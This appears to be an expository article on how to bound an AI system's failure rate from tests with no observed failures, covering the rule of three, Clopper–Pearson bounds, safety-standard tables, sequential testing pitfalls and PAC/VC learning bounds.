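# Certifying a low error rate in an AI system from tests that found no failures

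## What a run of error-free tests is meant to prove

Developers test AI systems before release by running them on a sample of cases and counting the failures. Even when there are none, developers can use statistics to calculate an upper limit on the system's failure rate, such as "at most one case in 1,000", with a known limit on the chance that the statement is wrong. A *certificate* is a statement of this kind. Developers can derive one from the classical statistics of yes-or-no trials for a single finished system, or from PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning theory for a system they chose using the data.

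The problem is older than modern AI. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what we can conclude about a program's future behavior after it has run for 1,000 hours without failing. They found that the reliability such testing can show is several orders of magnitude short of what uses like flight control require. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) distinguished the claim that a program rarely fails from the claim that it has no faults.

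Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chat assistant on its website. The developer tests the assistant on 3,000 prompts, and every answer passes. The developer now wants to publish an estimate of how often the assistant will fail in use.

### The terms, applied to the assistant

A *failure* is an output or action that breaks a rule fixed before testing, so that each test has a yes-or-no result. If the rule is "never recommend more than the licensed dose", an answer that recommends a double dose is a failure, but a clumsy, harmless answer is not. The number of failures depends on the rule. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applied three nested rules to the same 9,000 outputs per model, which came from 90 prompts. The strict rule counted only harmful answers, the medium rule added answers to prompts the model should have refused,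 and the broad rule added gibberish. A model can have no failures under the strict rule and several under the broad one, so a report of "no failures in 3,000" is incomplete until the developer publishes the rule.

The unit of counting needs the same care. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites the document Anthropic published with its Claude 2 model, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the 4 refers to prompts. Users receive individual responses, and the rate per response can't be calculated from the published numbers. In the pharmacy example, one test is one prompt with one answer.

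The *true failure rate*, p, is the probability that the system fails on one case drawn at random from a stated distribution. If p is 1 in 500, then 10,000 cases drawn this way will produce about 20 failures. Nobody observes p directly, and the failure rate in a sample can differ from it. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the example of a weather forecaster that always predicts "not rain" and might be wrong on 38 of 100 sampled days while its true error rate is 50%. For a language model, p also covers the model's own randomness, since the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

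The *tolerated rate*, ε, is the highest failure rate p that the certificate allows. It depends on how much harm a failure does. A rate of one in 1,000 might be acceptable for wrong opening hours but not for dangerous advice about doses.

The *confidence*, 1−δ, is how often the certification procedure avoids certifying a system whose p exceeds ε. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), such a system is certified at most 5 times in 100. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing AI agents for dangerous multi-step abilities, applies this requirement to every system above the tolerated rate. It requires very little for safe systems, and the procedure may return "unresolved" for them.

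Here, 95% confidence means that a system that fails too often has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular assistant is good enough. If 100 developers all submit systems that fail too often, around five may receive certificates, all of them false. Bertolino and Strigini criticised similar confidence levels, used to claim that a program is fault-free, for not accounting for how common faulty programs are.

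In *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.) sampling, every case is drawn from the same distribution, and no draw affects another. Picking 3,000 prompts at random from a year of customer messages comes close to this. If testers instead write 30 questions and rephrase each a hundred times, the cases are far from independent, because an assistant that handles the first phrasing of a question will probably handle most of the rest.

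The *use distribution* is the distribution of cases the system meets in deployment. Many prompts on the pharmacy's site will be about side effects. The same model on a bank's site would mostly get questions about cards and loans, and its p could be very different there. Littlewood and Strigini made this point about ordinary software. A reliability figure always applies to a program in a particular environment, even though people speak loosely of "the reliability" of a program. An operating system, for example, can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

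A *grader* is the person or program that decides whether a test result is a failure. It could be a pharmacist who reads the answers, a script that searches them for forbidden phrases, or a second language model. A script that searches only for brand names will pass a dangerous answer that uses the drug's generic name.

A *red-team campaign* is an organised search, by people or programs, for inputs that make the system fail. For example, a tester who gets a refusal might try again while claiming to be a doctor. Because each attempt builds on the one before, 3,000 red-team prompts are a different kind of evidence from 3,000 prompts picked at random.

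### Three claims from one clean record

After 3,000 passes, the developer might write "no failure was found", "failures are rarer than ε", or "no failure exists". These claims need different kinds of evidence, although they sound like weaker and stronger versions of the same claim. Statistics can support only the claim about ε.

"No failure was found" describes only past tests. Supporting that statement takes honest records and a sound grader but no statistics, and it implies nothing about the next prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) shows how little it can mean. The experiment gave language models the same prompts repeatedly, with 100 samples for each configuration, and every configuration produced some failures. At temperature zero, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, about 5.5%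 of answers still failed. The estimated failure rates started near zero when there were few samples and settled only after a moderate number of repeats. A tester who tries a prompt with a 5.5% failure rate only once will record a pass more than nine times in ten.

Bertolino and Strigini call a program correct if it executes correctly on every possible demand, and faulty otherwise. No finite sample of tests can establish that a program is correct, meaning that no failure exists for any input. An assistant that fails once in ten million prompts would pass a 3,000-prompt test about 9,997 times in 10,000, and its record would then be identical to that of an assistant that never fails.

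A common method in machine learning reports the average error across the test cases, plus or minus two standard deviations. If the test finds no errors, the standard deviation is also zero and the interval shrinks to a point, as though the test had shown that the error rate p is exactly zero. Langford calls this method misleading because the interval should still have some width after a perfect score on any finite test.

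Evidence that no failure exists has to come from something other than sampling, such as design inspection or formal proof. Bertolino and Strigini thought such a claim plausible for very simple programs (their example compares a sensor reading with a threshold) and for narrow kinds of failure that a proof can rule out. A chat assistant that accepts any text seems very different from either case. They report that, in their experience, the people who build or approve life-critical software see an extra check as raising the chance that no dangerous defect remains, while the reliability analysts who assess that software think in failure rates. The two groups can therefore draw different kinds of conclusion from the same test results without noticing.

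The remaining claim, "failures are rarer than ε", allows that failures exist but limits how often they occur. For the pharmacy assistant, the limit at 95% confidence is just under one in 1,000, provided that the conditions for a certificate hold. This is useful but modest, since a million prompts at that rate would still produce about 1,000 failures. Kaur argues that laboratories should publish the limit instead of reporting only "no harmful outputs observed". For example, zero harmful outputs on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of adversarial prompts, supports a rate of at most about one in 174 at 95% confidence. Readers can weigh that rate against the harm in question, which they cannot do with the bare report.

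The probability that the next output contains a failure of a kind not yet seen is closely related to p and easily mistaken for it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds this probability because developers can often fix or plan for the kinds of failure they know about. Suppose an assistant leaks customer addresses in 2% of its answers and has already done so in testing. Its p is at least 2%, but those leaks add nothing to the probability of an unseen kind of failure. When testing has found no failures, any failure would be of an unseen kind, so the two probabilities are equal.

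Published failure rates can bring legal trouble. Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a rate of "severe hallucinations" (seriously wrong statements that the model makes up) below 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general's office alleged that the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The settlement involved no monetary penalty (Orrick, *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement*, 2024), and the company contested the attorney general's press release (Legal Newsline, *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*). The episode does not establish the true rate. By Kaur's figures, a developer would need about 300,000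 independent tests to support a rate of 1 per 100,000 at 95% confidence using failure-free tests alone.

### Test data and training data

Developers build a system with a *training set* and judge the finished system with a *test set*. An error-free result means something different on each. An assistant that stored 3,000 training prompts with their approved answers and replied to everything else with nonsense would make no errors on its training set, but its true failure rate would be close to 100%. Fresh test prompts would reveal this almost at once.

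Each kind of data therefore has its own bound. In Langford's terms, a test-set bound uses examples that played no part in choosing the system. The only procedural requirement is that the developer commit to a system without knowing those examples. A train-set bound uses the same examples to choose and evaluate the system, so it has to allow for that choice. The PAC theorem does so through the number of systems the developer could have chosen.

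According to *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025), test-set bounds can be tight but require the developer to hold examples back from training, which is a drawback when examples are scarce, while train-set bounds let the developer train on every example but are often loose. Forsyth, in *A Little Learning Theory*, considers the bounds from training error far too loose to have practical significance, though he finds them reassuring. Langford, however, reports practical results from some of them, including for neural networks.

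The argument for trusting a system's test results does not apply to its training results, though people often and understandably confuse the two. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) explains the mistake. The test-set argument starts from one fixed system and shows that only a small share of the possible datasets would be misleading about it. Training, however, selects a system after the dataset is there, and selects it for doing well on exactly that dataset, so the dataset may well be one of the misleading ones for that system.

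The same mistake happens without any formula. Suppose the pharmacy assistant had at first failed on 12 of the 3,000 prompts, and the developer had corrected those failures and rerun the same 3,000 prompts with no failures. The second record would look identical to the clean record in the original example, but it would be a training record, because the developer used the prompts to shape the system they are now supposed to test. Untouched test sets are also rarer than they might seem. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes that unless people create the dataset themselves, someone else has probably already evaluated a classifier on it.

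### Conditions for a certificate

The developer must fix the system in advance. For the assistant, this means settling the model, its instructions and its settings before anyone involved in building it sees the test prompts. Changing any of these later produces a different system with no test record of its own. The rule for issuing the certificate must also be set in advance because, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out, a developer who chooses the number of tests or the pass mark after seeing results needs a separate calculation.

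To support a claim about the failure rate in use, the test cases must be independent draws from the distribution of prompts the system receives in use. Langford calls independent sampling from one distribution the only unverifiable assumption in his theory, and the rest of the theory depends on it. If the test prompts come from some other distribution, an error-free run limits the failure rate on prompts like those. Kaur stresses that it puts no limit on the rate in use without a further assumption linking the two distributions.

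The grader must also detect failures. Li and colleagues first assume a grader that is always right, then warn that replacing it with an imperfect one, such as a language model, can invalidate the guarantee, because it will count some failures as successes. If the pharmacy's grader misses dangerous doses stated in millilitres, the 3,000 passes give no assurance about doses in millilitres.

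## The bound for one fixed system with no observed failures

When the conditions for a certificate hold, a system with true failure rate p passes a single test with probability 1−p. Because the tests are independent, the system passes all n tests with probability (1−p)^n.

A system that fails on 1% of cases passes one test with probability 99%, 100 tests in a row with probability 37%, and 299 in a row with probability 4.95%. So 100 passes are weak evidence against a failure rate of 1%, and 299 passes are much stronger evidence.

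To turn this into a bound, set the probability of a clean record equal to δ, the permitted chance of a false certificate, and solve for p:

(1−p)^n = δ, so p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

Any system with a failure rate above 1 − δ^(1/n) would have less than a δ chance of passing all n tests, so this value is the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence 1−δ. For large n, it is very close to ln(1/δ)/n, where ln is the natural logarithm. The approximation is always slightly above the exact value, so a developer who uses it will not understate the bound.

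At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is 2.996, so the bound after n passes and no failures is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. If none of 1,500 patients has a bad reaction to a drug, the rate of bad reactions is below 1 in 500 at 95% confidence. For the pharmacy assistant's 3,000 passes, the bound is 0.0998% at 95% confidence and about 0.153%, or one in 650, at 99%.

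Developers usually start with the tolerated rate ε and need the smallest n for which (1−ε)^n is at most δ.

| Tolerated rate ε | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Duration of the 95% test at one test per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 5 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 50 minutes |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 4.6 million | 35 days |
| One in a billion | about 3 billion | about 4.6 billion | 95 years |

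All 299 tests have to pass. With 298 tests, a system with a 1% failure rate would still pass them all 5.004% of the time, just over the 5% that 95% confidence allows. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more tests, but dividing the tolerated failure rate ε by ten takes about ten times as many.

### The same numbers in a safety standard

Engineers used this table long before anyone tested language models. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic and software-based safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest, and gives each level a band of acceptable failure rates. Annex D of part 7 lists how much failure-free history an existing program needs to qualify for each level.

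For a function that acts only on demand, each demand counts as one test. At 95% confidence, the annex requires 300 failure-free demands for SIL 1 and 300,000 for SIL 4. For a function that runs continuously, the annex counts hours. If failures arrive at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to δ gives T = ln(1/δ)/λ, so the same 3 and 4.6 appear. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint the hourly figures:

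| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% | Failure-free hours at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁵ (as printed) |

The last cell can't be right, because it would make 99% confidence require fewer hours than 95%. The formula gives 4.6 × 10⁶ hours. With only 4.6 × 10⁵ failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour is about 37%. Analog Devices' engineering blog post *The Math Behind Proven in Use* derives the SIL 2 entries (30 and 46 million hours) from the strict end of the SIL 2 band. The same calculation for SIL 1 gives 3 and 4.6 million hours.

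Other published tables differ legitimately from this one by a factor of ten because they use the other end of each SIL band. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) uses the highest failure rate in each band, so SIL 1 needs only 3 × 10⁵ hours at 95% confidence and 4.6 × 10⁵ at 99%. Those hours support a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, the least that SIL 1 requires. Anyone who reuses such a table has to check which end of the band it is based on.

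The amount of testing required also depends on the confidence level. ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, requires only 70% confidence, as Analog Devices points out. At that level, demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes 12 million hours of testing instead of 30 million.

The formula can also be used to check recommendations that come without a derivation. EN 50129, a standard for railway signalling, recommends a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and 4, along with at least two years of experience, a safety analysis and detailed documentation. Schäbe and Braband (2015) note in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that the standard gives no further explanation. Even if those million hours contained no failures, they would support a rate of only about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 95% confidence. This is about 30 times the highest rate IEC 61508 allows for SIL 3, so the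 analysis and documentation would have to supply the rest of the case.

Annex D is guidance rather than a requirement. Schäbe and Braband reported in 2015 that it was controversial and under revision. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, called its information "sparse and sometimes misleading". Ladkin and Littlewood had heard from assessors about developers who wanted simply to enter their operating hours and read off a SIL. These critics don't dispute the arithmetic, but they object that the annex doesn't make clear what a developer must establish before using it, above all that runs of the software behave like independent trials.

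### Why no formula does better

A short proof shows that no statistical method can get a stronger bound from a record with no failures, so a better method would not reduce the three billion tests required.

Suppose a new procedure certifies, at 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is at most 0.1% after only 1,000 tests with no failures. A system whose failure rate p is just above 0.1% passes 1,000 tests in a row about 37% of the time. Each time it does, the procedure receives the same data that a perfect system would produce, so it issues a certificate. It therefore wrongly certifies this system about 37% of the time, although 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

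The argument works for any n and ε. A procedure that certifies every clean record will certify a system whose error rate is just above ε with probability close to (1−ε)^n, whatever calculation it uses. If (1−ε)^n exceeds δ, the procedure doesn't meet its guarantee. The 1,000-test procedure could meet its guarantee by certifying only about one in seven clean records, chosen at random, but few developers would want a certificate that depends on chance.

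The proof covers only methods that use the clean test record alone. A method that also uses prior evidence about the system, or measures how close each test came to failing, has more information but needs additional assumptions.

### What "95% confident" means

The probability that a particular certificate is true depends partly on how many of the submitted systems fail too often. The bound therefore doesn't justify Ladkin's explanation of 95% confidence as a more than "19-in-20" chance that the claim about the software is true.

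Most certificates can be false even when a certifier issues each one at 95% confidence. Suppose the certifier gives 3,000 tests to each of 1,000 assistants and certifies each one that passes them all as failing at most once in 1,000 cases. If 990 of the assistants have failure rates barely above that limit and the other ten fail only once in 10,000 cases, about 5% of the 990 and 74% of the ten will be certified. That makes about 49 false certificates and seven true ones, so roughly 87% are false.

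If the mix is reversed, with 990 good assistants and ten bad ones, the certifier issues about 733 true certificates and an average of 0.5 false ones. Almost every certificate is now true, even though the tests, the formula and the confidence level haven't changed. To get from "95% confident" to "95% probable", the certifier would need to know the mix of systems, or assume something about it, as Bayesian methods do.

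*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) states the guarantee as a probability of at least 1−δ that the true failure rate p lies below the computed bound. This is correct if the probability is understood to describe the bound, which changes from one run of the tests to the next, while p stays fixed. With δ = 0.05, the bound would be above p at least 95% of the time over many repetitions of the whole test. Once the developer has run the test and computed a bound of, say, 0.1%, both numbers in the statement "p is at most 0.1%" are fixed.

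### Records with one or two failures

A test that allows no failures often rejects systems that are good enough to certify. A system with half the tolerated failure rate passes the 2,995-test version only about 22% of the time. To pass nine times in ten, a system's failure rate must be about 1/28 of the tolerated rate. A developer may therefore prefer a longer test that allows one or two failures.

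C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the standard method for this in 1934. Their upper bound after k failures in n tests is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures equals δ. With k = 0, this is the equation (1−p)^n = δ again, so the rule of three is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a clean record. With one failure, the equation becomes

(1−p)^n + n·p·(1−p)^(n−1) = δ

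where the second term is the probability of exactly one failure. For the pharmacy assistant at 95% confidence, one failure in 3,000 tests would raise the bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and two would raise it to 0.21%. To certify a rate of 0.1% anyway, the developer would need a plan with about 4,740 tests if it allows one failure, or 6,290 if it allows two. Under the two-failure plan, the system with half the tolerated rate passes 39% of the time instead of 22%.

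The usual "95% Clopper–Pearson interval" in statistical software has a lower and an upper limit, with half of the 5% error probability assigned to each. With no failures in n tests, its upper limit is therefore about 3.7/n rather than 3/n. A certificate needs only the upper limit, so it can use the whole 5%, which gives the smaller bound.

GS and colleagues built an evaluation around this bound. They used simulations of moving robots to test *reinforcement-learning policies*, programs that learn by trial and error which action to take. The evaluation is meant for a company that buys such a policy from a vendor and can't inspect its workings. A simulated run, or episode, counts as a failure if the policy misses its task goal or exceeds a limit on safety violations. The simulator starts each episode from a fresh random state with fresh random noise, so the episodes are independent by construction,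 which is rarely true of tests of chat assistants.

They ran 10,000 episodes for each policy in each setting and certified a policy if the upper bound on its failure rate was at most 5%. Because they tested each policy under nine combinations of noise, they also had to deal with multiple chances of error. Nine separate bounds, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, could include at least one wrong bound as often as 61% of the time if the errors were independent. GS and colleagues therefore used the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted error by the number of bounds. Each bound gets δ = 0.1/9, and all nine hold together with 90% confidence. With no failures in 10,000 episodes the corrected bound is ln(90)/10,000, or 0.00045, about twice what a single bound at 90% would give. (They print it as 0.0004. An upper bound should really be rounded up.)

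In the noise-free setting, two of the twelve combinations of policy and simulated environment passed. One policy failed in 4.6% of episodes, which is below the 5% limit, but it was not certified because the upper bound on its failure rate was 5.1%. Another policy, trained to steer a simulated car, completed its task in all 10,000 episodes but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of them. If task failure had been the only rule, this policy would have had no observed failures and an upper bound of 0.04%.

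These results apply to the tested policies, not to the methods used to train them. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per method and environment, from a single random starting point.

With only a few hundred tests, even a fairly reliable system can fail to be certified. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested small models that answered multiple-choice questions only when their stated confidence was high enough. It used the Clopper–Pearson bound on 200 questions to try to certify the error rate among the answers given. None of the 22 combinations of model and task could be certified at an error rate of 10%. The best model, in the setting where it answered nearly every question, erred on about 8% of a separate test set. But certifying 10% from 200 answers allows at most 12 errors, even without Shen's correction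 for choosing the confidence threshold from the data, and a model with an 8% error rate makes about 16.

### Deciding when to stop

All these numbers assume that the developer chose the number of tests and the number of failures to allow before testing began. According to GS and colleagues, certifying a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. They suggest saving effort by testing adaptively, extending the sample only while early results leave certification feasible.

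A tester who commits to 105 episodes can safely stop at the third failure, because stopping early never produces a certificate. But suppose the tester certifies after 45 episodes if none has failed, otherwise continues to 77 and certifies if only one has failed, and otherwise continues to 105 and certifies if only two have. Each extension gives a bad policy another chance to pass. A policy that fails just over 5% of the time has a 9.9% chance of passing at 45 episodes, a 4.6% chance of first passing at 77, and a 3.1% chance of first passing at 105. Its total chance of being certified is about 17.6%, above the permitted 10%. With no limit on the number of extensions, a policy exactly at the tolerated rate would almost surely pass eventually.

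Starting over after a failure is worse. Suppose a developer leaves the system unchanged, resets the count at every failure, and keeps testing until it passes 2,995 cases in a row. A system that fails once in 1,000 cases will produce such a run after about 19,000 tests on average, and even a much less reliable system will eventually produce one. If the developer repairs the system after each failure, the new version needs a new test, but the developer still gets multiple chances to pass. A developer who submits ten versions, all slightly too unreliable, has up to a 40% chance of getting at least one certified.

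A developer who wants to look at the results along the way can do so by dividing δ among the looks. With three planned looks and a δ of 10%, each look gets 3.3%, and the test that allows no failures needs 67 clean episodes instead of 45. The developer can also keep the option of continuing indefinitely by assigning half of δ to the test that allows no failures, a sixth to the one that allows one failure, a twelfth to the next, and so on (the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on add up to one). For a tolerated rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the first test then needs 3,688 passes instead of 2,995. Statisticians have more efficient sequential methods, but they rely on the same kind of division.

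The exception is when the first failure ends the testing for good. The developer can then stop at any time before a failure and quote the ordinary bound for the tests completed so far. That bound is below the true p only if the system has passed so many tests without a failure that (1−p)^n is below δ. The probability of this is at most δ, however often the developer checks the results.

### Zeros in system cards

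AI developers release many new models with a *system card*, a document that describes the model and its test results. When a card reports a zero failure rate on ordinary or plainly harmful requests, a reader can compute the bound from the number of trials. If a model gave no harmful answers to 500 plainly harmful requests, the bound at 95% confidence is 0.6%. For 5,000 requests it is 0.06%, and for 50,000 it is 0.006%. If the card reports "0%" without the number of trials, the reader can't compute the bound.

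Rounding can hide failures. With 10,000 trials, a rate printed as "0.0%" could mean zero to four failures. The bound is 0.03% with no failures but about 0.09% with four, so the reader needs the count as well as the percentage.

If a card counts several answers to each prompt, those answers are not independent tests, and the cautious reading uses the number of prompts.

Cards often split their results by topic, which again raises the problem of multiple bounds. If a card covers 20 topics with 500 requests each and no failures, the 95% bound for any one topic chosen in advance is 0.6%. The Bonferroni correction doubles this to ln(400)/500, or 1.2%, for a claim at 95% confidence that all 20 topics are below the limit. Pooling all 10,000 requests and treating them as random draws from an even mixture of the topics gives a bound of 0.03%, but it applies only to the average over that mixture. A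 model that failed on 0.5% of the requests in one topic and never in the others would have an average failure rate of 0.025%, which is within the pooled bound.

A bound on plainly harmful requests is a rate per harmful request, which can look alarming next to a rate per user request. If one request in 1,000 is plainly harmful and the model complies with at most 0.6% of those, it gives harmful answers to plainly harmful requests at most six times per million requests overall. This conversion requires a reliable figure for how common plainly harmful requests are. It also assumes that users make them as plainly as the testers did, without the disguises and repeated attempts of a deliberate attack.

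## The PAC bound when the system was chosen using the data

The bound for a fixed system no longer holds once the developer has used the test cases to train the system, to pick the best of several versions or to repair failures. The PAC bound still holds, but it requires more cases, and how many more depends on how many different systems the developer could have ended up with.

### Valiant's criterion

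Leslie Valiant introduced PAC learning in 1984. In his framework, a *learner* is any procedure that takes examples with their correct answers and returns a function. Suppose the pharmacy wants a filter that reads each incoming message and decides whether to forward it to a human pharmacist. The examples are past messages, each with a pharmacist's yes-or-no decision, and the filter fails when its decision differs from the pharmacist's. The *hypothesis class*, H, is the set of all filters the learner could return.

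*Introduction to Machine Learning* (Shashua, 2008) defines the criterion for a learner that receives n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner must return a function whose true error rate is at most ε. The class H is learnable if some learner can do this for every ε and δ, using a finite n that works for every distribution and every member of H that might be supplying the correct answers. "Approximately correct" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) explains as an allowance for unrepresentative samples.

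Because n can't depend on the distribution, the pharmacy doesn't need to know anything about its customers' messages in advance. The guarantee applies only if future messages come from the same distribution as the examples.

This version of the criterion assumes the *realizable case*, in which some member of H makes no errors. The bound that matters most for certification does not need that assumption.

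### The proof for a finite class

Suppose the filter checks 20 yes-or-no features of a message, such as whether it mentions a child or a dose, and forwards the message if a particular combination is present. A rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so there are 3^20 possible rules, or about 3.5 billion.

We call a rule bad if its true error rate is above ε. As in the calculation for a fixed system, a single bad rule chosen before anyone sees the data gets all n examples right with probability at most (1−ε)^n, which is less than e^(−εn).

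The learner, however, picks its rule after seeing the data, so the proof has to cover every rule it might pick. The *union bound* does this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, whether or not the events are related. There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any bad rule gets all n examples right is at most |H|·e^(−εn). Setting this to δ and solving for n gives

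n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

With this many examples, the probability is at least 1−δ that every rule in H with no errors on the sample has a true error rate of at most ε. Because this covers all the error-free rules at once, it holds for the chosen rule no matter how the learner selects among them.

For the 3.5 billion rules, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence, n is 2,497, compared with about 300 for a single rule fixed in advance. Choosing among billions of rules requires only about eight times as many examples because the formula uses the logarithm of the class size. Gourdeau gives the theorem its usual name, Occam's razor, and credits it to Blumer and colleagues (1987). The name makes sense if we measure a rule's simplicity by the length of its description. At most 2^b rules can be written in b bits, so each extra bit adds ln(2)/ε examples, which is 69 at a tolerated error rate of 1%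 and 693 at 0.1%.

This proof does not assume that H contains a perfect rule. Shashua does assume it, but only to guarantee that the learner will find a rule with no errors on the sample. The theorem is still true if the best of the 3.5 billion rules errs on 2% of messages. In that case, for at least 95% of samples of 2,497 messages, no rule will fit the whole sample and there will be nothing to certify. A developer who does find a candidate with no errors on the sample can therefore use the bound without claiming that H contains a perfect rule.

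Realizability matters much more if the goal is to find the best rule in a class that has no perfect one. Shashua's bound for getting within one percentage point of the best rule's error rate is (2/ε²)·ln(2|H|/δ), or about 513,000 examples instead of 2,497. A rule with a 1% error rate will rarely produce a long error-free record, but telling a 20% error rate from a 21% one requires precise estimates of both, which take many more examples because of chance variation in the sample.

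In an intermediate case, every input has one definite correct answer but no member of H gets them all right. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* that the number of examples needed can then fall back to order 1/ε if there is a limit on how many inputs any two members of H disagree about. Without such a limit, it stays at order 1/ε².

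### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

The finite-class formula is useless if H is infinite, as it is when a rule contains an adjustable number. Suppose a dose checker accepts every dose between a lower and an upper limit. There are infinitely many pairs of limits, but on any given sample, many of them accept exactly the same doses. On 1,000 different doses, an interval can accept any unbroken run of them or none at all, which makes 500,501 possible patterns, compared with 2^1000 for unrestricted functions.

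*Shattering* makes this idea precise. A class shatters a set of inputs if its members can label those inputs in every possible way. Intervals shatter any two doses, since an interval can accept both, neither, or either one alone. They can't shatter three, because an interval that accepts the lowest and the highest must also accept the middle one. The *VC dimension*, d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, so d = 2 for intervals.

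For straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side, d = 3. A line can separate three points in all eight ways if they form a triangle, but it can't do this for any four points. If the four points form a convex four-sided figure, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the rest, no line separates that point from the other three. With k numerical features instead of two, flat boundaries have d = k + 1.

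Unlike in these examples, d can exceed the number of adjustable numbers. Shashua describes a class of sine waves with only two adjustable numbers, which labels a point by whether the wave is above or below zero there. This class has infinite VC dimension because a fast enough wave can match any labels. A finite class has d of at most log₂|H|, since shattering d inputs takes 2^d different functions.

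If n is larger than d, a class can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways, where e is about 2.718. This number grows like a power of n instead of doubling with every new input. To turn it into a bound, the proof imagines a second sample of the same size and counts labellings of the 2n inputs together. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, gives a version with explicit constants. With probability at least 1−δ, every member of H with no errors on the sample has a true error rate of at most

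2·(d·log₂(2en/d) + log₂(2/δ))/n

For the dose checker, this requires about 6,730 examples for a 1% error rate at 95% confidence. A particular learner can need far fewer. If the correct rule is an interval, and the learner always returns the narrowest interval that contains all the acceptable doses in the sample, it can err only by rejecting acceptable doses near the two ends. Shashua makes this argument for rectangles. For an interval, if the error rate is above ε, at least one end has a gap that has probability above ε/2 and contains no examples. This gives n ≥ (2/ε)·ln(2/δ), or 738 examples.

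If d is infinite, no number of examples is enough. To prove this, Shashua supposes that a learner needs only m examples, then takes 2m inputs that the class shatters, makes them all equally likely, and decides each correct answer by tossing a coin. The class contains a function that matches whatever the coins produce, so this is still the realizable case. But the learner sees at most half of the inputs and can only guess the rest, so its average error is at least 25%, however large m is.

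### How many examples learning really needs

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved in 1989 that n of order (d·ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough for any learner that returns a member of H with no errors on the sample. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) compares this with two lower bounds, also from 1989. For small ε and δ, no learner can succeed on every distribution with fewer than (d−1)/(32ε) examples, or with fewer than ((1−ε)/ε)·ln(1/δ). Together these lower bounds are of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Apart from constant factors, the upper bound was larger only by a factor of ln(1/ε) on the d term, which is about 7 for an error rate of 0.1%.

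Hanneke closed the gap, up to a constant factor, with a learner that trains many functions on overlapping parts of the sample and takes a majority vote. This learner is *improper*, meaning it may return a function outside H. For example, if three dose checkers accept 0–20 mg, 10–50 mg and 40–60 mg, their majority accepts 10–20 mg and 40–50 mg, which is not a single interval. A *proper* learner, which always returns a member of H, can close the gap for some classes but not others. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues proved in *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (2020) that a support vector machine, a standard method for finding flat boundaries, is optimal for the class of such boundaries.

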